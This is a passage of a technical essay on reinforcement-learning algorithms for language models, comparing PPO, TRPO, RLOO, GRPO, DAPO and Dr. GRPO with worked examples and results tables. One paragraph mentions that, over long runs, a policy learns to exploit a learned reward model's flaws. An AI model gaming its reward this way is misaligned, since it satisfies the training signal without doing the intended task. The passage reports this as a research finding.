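On Walker2d, standard PPO beats standard TRPO by 501 points. The details account for 408 of those points, averaged over the two possible orders of switching the algorithm and adding the details. On Hopper, they account for 397 of 470 points. On Humanoid, they account for 288 points, more than PPO's lead of 220, because TRPO with the details beats PPO. The Humanoid result may overstate TRPO's performance, since Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of details but gave PPO the standard set.

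They also trained PPO without the clip, again searching for the best details. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, so the clip made a clear difference only on Walker2d. In the original PPO experiments, removing the clip had ruined performance. The learning rate probably explains much of the contrast. The best settings without clipping used a policy learning rate 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's, and smaller steps also keep the policy close to the one that sampled the data. The clip also doesn't guarantee that ratios stay within the band. Every ratio equals 1 at the first step on a batch, so the clip has no effect on that step. In later steps, updates for other actions can push a ratio outside the band, because all actions share the same parameters. In the Humanoid runs, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit.

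### A sweep of choices and a list of 37

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks to test over 50 design choices. They sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture and advantage estimation, and sampled random combinations within each group. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a researcher would get by trying about 20 combinations of the other choices in the group and keeping the best.

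PPO's objective did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. Plain policy gradients did worse on all five, probably because they work poorly with repeated passes over the same data. These results do not conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' comparison, because the sweep did not include TRPO.

Some of the largest effects came from choices that papers rarely discussed. Starting the policy network with much smaller weights in its last layer raised the Humanoid score by 66%. Normalising the inputs was crucial on every task except Hopper. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on two tasks but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. A $\lambda$ of 0.9 worked well on every task. Clipping the critic's updates, a feature of OpenAI's code, made results worse. Lowering the learning rate over time improved performance by 15% on Ant, a four-legged robot, but helped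 very little on other tasks. Engstrom and colleagues, however, had found it necessary for PPO's best results.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) is a guide to reproducing OpenAI's results. Thirteen of the details apply to all tasks, 9 to Atari, 9 to robotics, 5 to networks with memory, and 1 to actions made up of several choices. One of the Atari details is pressing the fire button to start games that wait for it, and apparently nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where this step had come from. Another is dividing pixel values by 255, which looks trivial, but in informal tests without it the first update changed the policy drastically.

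OpenAI's official PPO code also changed, and its scores varied between versions. On the Atari game Breakout, the PPO paper reported 274.8, a later version of the code scored 114.26, and the final version scored about 409 in ICLR Blog Track's tests.

### How many runs are enough

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much luck affects published rankings. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on Atari 100K, then drew small random sets of runs to imitate typical papers, most of which had used three or five runs. Getting a reliable median score took 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, two sets from the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

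Small samples can also bias the median. SPR's median score was on average 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100, a difference of more than a third of its real lead over its predecessor, DrQ(ε). Other comparisons used different scoring rules for different algorithms. The CURL paper reported the best score reached during training, and so ranked CURL above data-efficient Rainbow. When Agarwal and colleagues scored both the same way, data-efficient Rainbow did better.

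"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" calculated the chance that a supposedly better algorithm beats the older one on a randomly chosen game from Procgen, a set of 16 games. For several published improvements the chance was only 50–70%, where 50% would mean no advantage, and for one it was 40–50%. This measure ignores the size of each win, so a method with a few large gains can still score poorly.

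Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which needs fewer runs than the median. But repeating runs gets harder as training takes more compute. Wei and colleagues' 2026 comparison of PPO with GRPO used five seeds for simple control tasks, three for training language models on mathematics, and one for long tasks in a computer terminal.

### What the name PPO refers to

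These studies can be read as evidence that details matter more than the choice of algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues' results support this directly, since adding the details usually changed the score more than switching between PPO and TRPO, and the details helped both algorithms.

Another interpretation is that a named algorithm is a set of implementation details and has no fixed merit apart from them. The Breakout scores fit this view, and so do the interactions between details. Clipping matters a great deal at one learning rate and much less at a lower one, and a larger network can severely hurt PPO's performance while improving TRPO's. Even a detail that helps on average can hurt performance when combined with certain others.

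For someone choosing software, OpenAI's PPO was a good package whether or not the clip was responsible for its performance. But to judge whether good ideas are running out, we need to know which idea produced which gain. If we tracked only named algorithms, we would attribute PPO's lead over TRPO to the clip, when it came mostly from unadvertised details. We would also miss the changes that raised PPO's Breakout score from 114 to 409, because the name stayed the same.

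## 2023 to January 2025: removing the critic

Between 2023 and January 2025, several groups that trained language models dropped PPO's critic and returned to versions of REINFORCE, with a baseline computed from extra sampled answers. One was GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1.

### What a critic costs

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured memory use while training a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. The critic, with its gradients and optimiser state, took up 46% of GPU memory, while the reward model, which is not trained at this stage, took up 4%.

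A critic is also hard to train on text because it has to predict the final reward from every partial answer. For a 2,000-token solution, it makes 2,000 predictions, with only one reward to check them against. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives this difficulty as a reason for doing without a critic.

Li and colleagues pointed to three differences between text generation and the problems PPO was built for. Software can generate a whole answer quickly. The next state is deterministic, because it is the text so far plus the chosen token. The reward is for the whole answer, not for individual tokens. Under these conditions, generating another answer to the same prompt is a quick way to estimate the expected reward.

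### ReMax and RLOO

ReMax makes two attempts at each prompt. The software samples one answer in the usual way and produces the other greedily, always taking the most probable token. The greedy answer's reward is the baseline:

$$A = r(y) - r(y_{\text{greedy}})$$

The greedy answer doesn't depend on the sampled answer, so the gradient stays unbiased. ReMax used about 46% less memory than PPO and ran about 1.6 times as fast. It also doesn't have PPO's clipping range, $\lambda$, critic learning rate or number of passes over each batch to tune.

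Li and colleagues tested ReMax with learned reward models, which give graded scores. ReMax suits pass-or-fail rewards less well, because the baseline can then only be 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is wrong, the baseline is 0 and ReMax is the same as REINFORCE without a baseline. If the greedy answer is right, correct samples get an advantage of 0, so the model learns only from incorrect ones.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this by sampling $k$ answers and comparing each one with the average of the others:

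$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, used RLOO to train models on human preferences and examined which of PPO's components were useful. They argued that PPO guards against noisy updates, which can ruin a policy that starts out random, such as a robot's, but rarely endanger a language model. A language model has already learned to concentrate its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less noisy.

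Their experiments with $\lambda$ support this. The reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, so the added bias hurt more than the reduced noise helped. The clip was active less than 5% of the time, and removing it either improved the reward slightly or made no difference.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over a reference answer. The tasks were summarising posts and replying in dialogues, and the models had about 7 billion parameters.

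| Method | Critic | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient, $\lambda = 1$, no clip or ratio | yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | no | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | no | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | no | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

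The second and third rows differ mainly in the critic, and their scores differ by only 0.3 to 3 points. Most of the improvement over PPO came from setting $\lambda$ to 1, removing the clip, and sampling several answers per prompt. Dropping the critic was worthwhile because it saved memory without reducing quality.

PPO's scores on dialogue are probably too low to be a fair baseline. With Llama, its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers, so PPO may have been run with poor settings. Ahmadian and colleagues also used short texts and learned rewards, so their results do not establish how much a critic helps on long mathematical solutions.

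### The GRPO objective

GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to each problem from the old policy, scores them, and then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|} \Big]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and its token $t$ contributes

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

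The expression with the minimum is PPO's clipped objective, where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$ in answer $i$. GRPO changes how it computes the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result. Dividing by $|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of each answer, and dividing by $G$ averages over the answers in the group.

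The last term is a KL penalty. PPO-based systems subtract it from the reward, where it complicates the advantages. GRPO puts it directly into the objective and estimates it for each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where both probabilities are those of the token in question. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.20 in the reference model to 0.30. The log-ratio used with PPO is 0.41, and GRPO's estimate is 0.07. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.10, the log-ratio is −0.69, which acts as a bonus, while GRPO's estimate is 0.31. Over many tokens sampled from the current policy, both average to the KL divergence, but GRPO's version is never negative.

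*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward for each reasoning step. A second model scores the steps, the algorithm normalises these scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the current step and all later ones. This gives tokens in the same answer different advantages, but it needs a model that can score unfinished reasoning.

### A group of eight

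Suppose the software samples eight answers and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = 1.29, and a wrong one gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The advantages sum to zero. Suppose one of the wrong answers is 2,000 tokens long and the other seven answers are 500 tokens each.

| Answers | Reward | Tokens in each | Advantage | Weight per token ($A_i / (G\,\lvert y_i \rvert)$) |
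|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | 1 | 500 | +1.29 | +0.00032 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | 500 | −0.77 | −0.00019 |
| 1 wrong | 0 | 2,000 | −0.77 | −0.00005 |

The last column gives each token's weight in the first update, when every importance ratio is 1. Each token in the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in the short wrong answers. Dr. GRPO later removed this bias.

*DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Its algorithm, GRPO, was then equivalent to REINFORCE with normalised advantages, a KL penalty and a loss divided by the length of each answer.

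### From DeepSeekMath to R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that it had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores on two Chinese benchmarks rose by 6.4 and 4.2 points, although the training problems came only from GSM8K and MATH. All these scores are for the same model before and after training, so we can't tell from them whether PPO would have done as well.

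A year later the company trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and that taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches without having been shown how.

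| | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on worked solutions | DeepSeek-V3-Base, not fine-tuned |
| Reward | learned reward model | automatic checks of answer and format |
| Answers per problem | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Score | 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH | 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 |

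R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, or about 5.3 million answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek's researchers doubled the limit on answer length without changing the learning rule, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected examples. This made the model's answers more readable and the model more widely useful, but its AIME score was similar, at 79.8% according to Nature Asia.

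### How much was due to GRPO

GRPO raised scores by about 5 points on MATH in one case and 62 on AIME in the other. The benchmarks differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, but the contrast is too large to attribute to GRPO alone. Between the two runs, DeepSeek changed the starting model, the reward, the permitted response length and the amount of training.

The change of reward probably mattered because it allowed such a long training run. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because they had found that, over a long run, a policy learns to exploit the reward model's flaws. For the same reason, they used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last reinforcement learning stage.

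*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) tested whether such a result needs GRPO. It used ordinary PPO, including the critic, with simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty, and started from the same 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had used for a smaller version of R1-Zero. After a tenth as many training steps, the resulting model beat DeepSeek's on AIME 2024, on a 500-problem sample of MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

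The comparison is not controlled, because the two teams used different software and may have used different problems and batch sizes. The amount of computation per step can also vary widely. The comparison therefore cannot show that PPO is better than GRPO, and later work compared the two algorithms more carefully. But it does show that this kind of training does not require removing the critic.

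*Open-Reasoner-Zero* also sets $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1. These settings bring PPO close to GRPO, because the critic then serves only as a baseline. The remaining difference is that PPO's baseline can change from token to token, while GRPO uses the same one throughout an answer.

In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a third method to reach a similar score, 77.5% on AIME 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the model without a critic. As in GRPO, the baseline was the mean reward of several answers to the same problem, but the rest of the algorithm was different. The model had a 128,000-token context and had learned from examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so its starting point was not comparable with R1-Zero's.

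Du and colleagues objected to critics for more than the computation they require. It is useful for a model to learn to find and correct its own mistakes. But a critic would estimate a lower chance of success after a mistake and so penalise it, even in an answer that ends up correct.

On average, a group-mean baseline discourages a wrong turn as much as an accurate critic does, but with more noise. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 before the wrong turn and 0.3 after it. With $\lambda = 0$, an accurate critic gives the wrong turn an advantage of −0.2 every time. With a group mean of 0.5 and no normalisation, the advantage is +0.5 in the 30% of cases where the model recovers and −0.5 in the other 70%, which also averages −0.2. An inaccurate critic is a more serious problem, because it can penalise harmless steps.

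GRPO alone was not enough to produce a jump like R1-Zero's, and a team that used PPO got comparable results from the same starting model. GRPO's advantages were simpler code and lower memory use. Most of R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME probably came from the base model, the checkable rewards and the length of training. Crediting all of it to GRPO would make every later improvement look tiny by comparison and exaggerate diminishing returns.

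### What is particular to GRPO

Lambert argues that these algorithms are much alike, and that in practice GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in where it applies the KL penalty and whether it clips the ratios. Many recipes for reasoning models have since dropped the KL penalty, and RLOO can also use clipping.

In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek's researchers set $\epsilon$ to 10, where PPO's usual value is 0.2. The lower limit on the ratio was then −9, which no ratio can reach, and the upper limit was 11, so clipping would rarely take effect. They warned that a smaller value could cut off the gradient for many tokens and make the model worse.

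Unlike RLOO, GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With three correct answers out of eight, RLOO gives correct answers an advantage of +0.71 and incorrect ones −0.43, and GRPO's advantages are 1.8 times as large. With only one correct answer, they are 2.6 times as large. The division therefore gives more weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Researchers began to dispute in 2025 whether this is desirable.

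### How good a baseline the group mean is

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out how much accuracy GRPO loses by estimating its baseline from a handful of answers. Their main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the importance ratios and the KL penalty. The baseline is the average of the other answers' rewards, as in RLOO. They showed that the gradient estimate for a problem is then an average over all pairs of answers:

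$$\hat{g} = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2} \big[ \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x) \big] (r_i - r_j)$$

Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and they have studied its errors since the 1940s. In GRPO, only pairs with one right and one wrong answer contribute to this average, and each pushes the policy towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. The group of eight with three correct answers has 15 such pairs out of 28.

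Zhou and colleagues compared this estimate with one that uses an ideal baseline, the policy's true average reward on the problem, which is unknown in practice. The standard theory splits the error of a U-statistic into two parts. The first is the error that would remain even with the ideal baseline, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. The second comes from estimating the baseline and shrinks in proportion to $1/G^2$, so it soon becomes negligible next to the first as the group grows.

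In the earlier one-parameter model, half of the answers are right and the true gradient is 0.25. The ideal baseline of ½ leaves no error in this model, so the model isolates the second part.

| Group size | Standard deviation with no baseline | Standard deviation with the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.088 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.006 |

With only two answers per prompt, the baseline for each is the other's single pass or fail, which is worse than having no baseline. With eight answers, the average of the others roughly halves the noise, and with 64 it removes nearly all of it.

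Zhou and colleagues measured the same errors in three versions of a language model with half a billion parameters, on 500 arithmetic problems. At a group size of 8, the group mean was already close to the ideal baseline, and at 32 or 64 the two were almost indistinguishable. DeepSeek used groups of 64 and 16 answers, so it lost little by using the group mean instead of the ideal baseline.

When the number of answers per update is fixed, larger groups leave fewer answers for other problems. The theory gives a best group size that depends on the model and the data but not on that total. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that group size matters little over a wide range. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, groups of 32 did best at all but the earliest checkpoint, but they ran each setting five times and most of the differences were not statistically significant.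 With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the best size was 64 for the two smaller totals and 128 for the largest. They ran each of these settings only once, and accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 78.2% for every size from 4 to 128.

According to their theory, no baseline that depends only on the problem does better than the group mean when groups are large, assuming the size of an answer's gradient is unrelated to its reward. This result doesn't cover PPO's critic, whose prediction also depends on the text written so far. When a solution has clearly gone wrong halfway through, a good critic can lower its prediction for the remaining tokens, while the group mean stays the same throughout the answer.

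## March 2025: DAPO and Dr. GRPO change clipping, length weighting and normalisation

In March 2025, two groups published fixes to GRPO within four days of each other. One was *DAPO* (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to score 47% on AIME 2024. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached only 30% when they tried to repeat this with plain GRPO. They blamed entropy collapse, noisy rewards and unstable training, and suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. With DAPO, they reached 50%.

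Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", came from Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that two divisions in GRPO's formula bias the update, and they removed both.

Both groups also dropped the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues pointed out that an automatic check, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy drifts.

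### A higher upper limit for clipping

DAPO keeps the usual lower clipping limit of 0.8 and raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28. The table shows how far the probability of a token in a good answer can rise before clipping removes its gradient.

| Probability when sampled | Upper limit at 1.2 | Upper limit at 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 (never reached) | 1.152 (never reached) |

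No probability can exceed 1, so the likely token can rise to 0.999 without reaching the limit, while the unlikely one must stop after a gain of 0.002. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. They think this partly explains the entropy collapse, because training can freely reinforce tokens that are already likely but can promote rare ones only slowly.

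The limit resets with each batch of rollouts, on which DAPO makes 16 gradient updates. A token whose probability starts at 0.01 and rises to the limit in every batch needs 22 batches to pass 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The change is small compared with the $\epsilon$ of 10 that DeepSeek used in the first stage of R1.

With the higher limit, entropy stayed up and the rollouts varied more. DAPO leaves the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero, which would reduce variety.

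### Replacing groups that teach nothing

As the model improves, more groups contain only correct answers and provide no signal, so each batch has fewer useful problems and its gradient gets noisier. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps generating until it has 512 problems with mixed results.

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers has zero variance with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

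| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 20% or 80% | 16.8% | 2.8% | about 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of 8, 44% of the groups would have zero variance, and with groups of 16, which DAPO uses, 32% would. Even very large groups would not help with the 11% of problems that the model had always or never solved.

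When 32% of groups are discarded, filling a batch takes about one and a half times as many groups. Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling adds little time because a batch has to wait for its longest answers anyway, though this applies only when generation and training take turns. Their run with dynamic sampling also reached the same score sooner. DAPO passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, but that count leaves out the answers that DAPO generated and discarded.

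### Averaging over answers or over tokens

GRPO divides by answer length, which gives long and short answers the same total weight. Suppose a group of four contains two correct answers of 450 tokens each and two wrong ones, of 100 and 1,000 tokens. Half the answers are right, so GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of −1.

DAPO instead sums the loss over all tokens and divides by the number of tokens in the group, here 2,000. Dr. GRPO divides by the number of answers and by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, here set to 1,000. It also doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation, so the advantage for a wrong answer is −0.5.

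| Method | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.0025 | −0.00025 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| DAPO | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.000125 | −0.000125 | −0.0125 | −0.125 |

Only the comparison within each row matters, since the learning rate can offset a difference in overall size. GRPO penalises each token of the short wrong answer ten times as heavily as each token of the long one. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers faster than long ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the same weighting favours short ones.

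Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, and averaging per answer penalised these too lightly, so length and entropy grew in an unhealthy way. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, also from March 2025, used the same token-level average as DAPO.

DAPO's published formula averages over the tokens in one problem's group of answers, so problems have roughly equal weight. The code in *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running DAPO in the open-source training library verl, averages over all the tokens in a minibatch, so problems with long answers get more weight. Under Dr. GRPO, a token's weight does not depend on the length of any answer.

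Liu and colleagues also found length bias in five open-source implementations of PPO, including verl and the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, although PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

### Answers that run out of space

Training software cuts off an answer that reaches the maximum length. The answer then counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly finished. Yu and colleagues first tried overlong filtering, which leaves truncated answers out of the loss. Training became more stable and scores improved.

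DAPO also introduced a gradual penalty for long responses. Its basic reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. There is no deduction up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that, the deduction grows linearly, reaching 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one that finishes at the limit earns 0, which is still more than any wrong answer earns.

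Filtering removes a misleading punishment, but it also removes any pressure on the model to finish in time, which the gradual penalty provides. The blogger kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that excluding answers creates no pressure against the unwanted behaviour, which users of the finished model will still encounter.

### Which part of DAPO deserves the credit

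Yu and colleagues added the changes one at a time and reported the AIME 2024 score at each stage, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Recipe | Score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | 6 |
| + higher upper clip limit | 38% | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42% | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | 8 |

Because the changes overlap, each one's share of the 20 points depends on the order in which they were added. Dynamic sampling was added last, when the model was strongest and probably produced the most all-correct groups, so it filtered out more uninformative groups than it would have at the start. Token-level loss was added after two other changes that dealt with long answers, which may have left little for it to improve. Yu and colleagues valued it mainly for stability.

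Two of DAPO's developers later repeated parts of the experiment with verl. The full recipe scored 52%, compared with 50% without dynamic sampling and 44% without either dynamic sampling or token-level loss. By this count, dynamic sampling added 2 points and token-level loss added 6, almost the reverse of the original result. The 44% run used different GPUs and software versions, which may account for some of the 6 points.

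The same developers state that most of the original experiments, including the best one, left out overlong filtering because it overlapped with the length penalty. So the final recipe did not include the filtering credited with six points, even though the plus signs in the published table suggest that it did.

Random sampling of answers alone gives each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and separate training runs also vary, so the gains of one and two points could easily be noise. The total gain of 20 points is too large to be noise, and because all the runs started from the same model, it is good evidence that the combined changes worked. The three-point lead over DeepSeek is weaker evidence because DAPO trained on its own set of 17,000 problems, rewritten so that every answer was a whole number and easy to check.

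### What Dr. GRPO gained

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO. Liu and colleagues show the difference in length in a graph but don't give a number for it.

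"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training", the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, suggests that R1-Zero's growing answers, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning, may partly reflect GRPO's bias towards longer wrong answers. On 500 problems, R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965, a ratio of 1.65. But the ratio was already 1.67 for the base model, before training. The comparison is rough because the two models failed different problems, but it gives no sign that GRPO lengthened wrong answers in particular.

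The result that drew the most attention was a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (43.3%) after 27 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs. The best competing model of the same size trained directly from a base model solved 8. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, however, a different competing model scored higher, with 83.8% against 80.0%. Liu and colleagues did not report training the 7-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO in the same recipe, so it is unclear from the score how much Dr. GRPO contributed.

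The size of the gain also depends on how the base model is prompted. With the template used in training, a fixed text placed around each question, the base model averaged 26.5% on the five benchmarks. Without a template, it averaged 38.2%. The trained model averaged 51.4%, a gain of about 25 points over the first score or 13 over the second. Liu and colleagues concluded that the template had damaged abilities that training then restored.

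### The standard deviation of right and wrong

For pass-or-fail rewards, the disputed standard deviation has a simple form. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the average reward is $k/G$. Each right answer lies $(G-k)/G$ above the average, and each wrong one lies $k/G$ below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\left(\frac{G-k}{G}\right)^2 + (G-k)\left(\frac{k}{G}\right)^2\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

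Dividing by $\sigma$ gives GRPO's advantages: $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for a wrong one. Bay and Yearick then add up the contributions of the whole group. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones. The right answers contribute $k\sqrt{(G-k)/k} = \sqrt{k(G-k)}$ times $\bar{s}_+$, and the wrong ones contribute minus the same amount times $\bar{s}_-$. After division by $G$, the update for one problem is

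$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

This ignores length weighting and holds for the first update on a batch, before clipping has any effect. Subtracting the mean reward introduces a factor of $\sigma^2$, which GRPO's division by $\sigma$ reduces to $\sigma$. DAPO keeps GRPO's multiplier but replaces the groups in which $\sigma$ is zero. The table gives the multipliers for groups of eight, relative to an even split.

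| Right answers out of 8 | $\sigma$ | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 66% | 44% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 87% | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 97% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 100% | 100% |

GRPO's multiplier, like Dr. GRPO's, is largest for evenly split groups. "Difficulty bias" means that GRPO discounts the hardest and easiest problems less than Dr. GRPO does, not that it concentrates on them. Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the size of the update, but that is exact only if $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ has the same length for every problem, which may not hold for a language model.

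With very large groups, Dr. GRPO's multiplier raises the average pass rate $p$, while GRPO's raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. GRPO therefore gives an improvement from 5% to 10% nearly twice as much weight as one from 50% to 55%. Liu and colleagues call this weighting a bias because it departs from the average score, but a developer who cares most about problems the model can barely solve might want it.

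Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own single adjustable parameter. The hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. This is weak support for dividing by $\sigma$, because learning on one simulated problem cannot help or harm another. Also, $\sigma$ never exceeds ½, so at the same learning rate Dr. GRPO takes steps at most half as large as GRPO's.

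A comparison in a real model faces the same difficulty. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that dropping the division by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages about threefold when one answer in eight is right, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128 answers. The Adam optimiser largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, but not a change in the relative weight of each problem.

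That change may be small in practice. Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the total update would come from Big-Math problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90%. For very large groups, the share is 24.7% with GRPO and 13.9% with Dr. GRPO. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%, because many groups at the extremes had zero variance and contributed nothing under either rule.

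### Normalising over the batch

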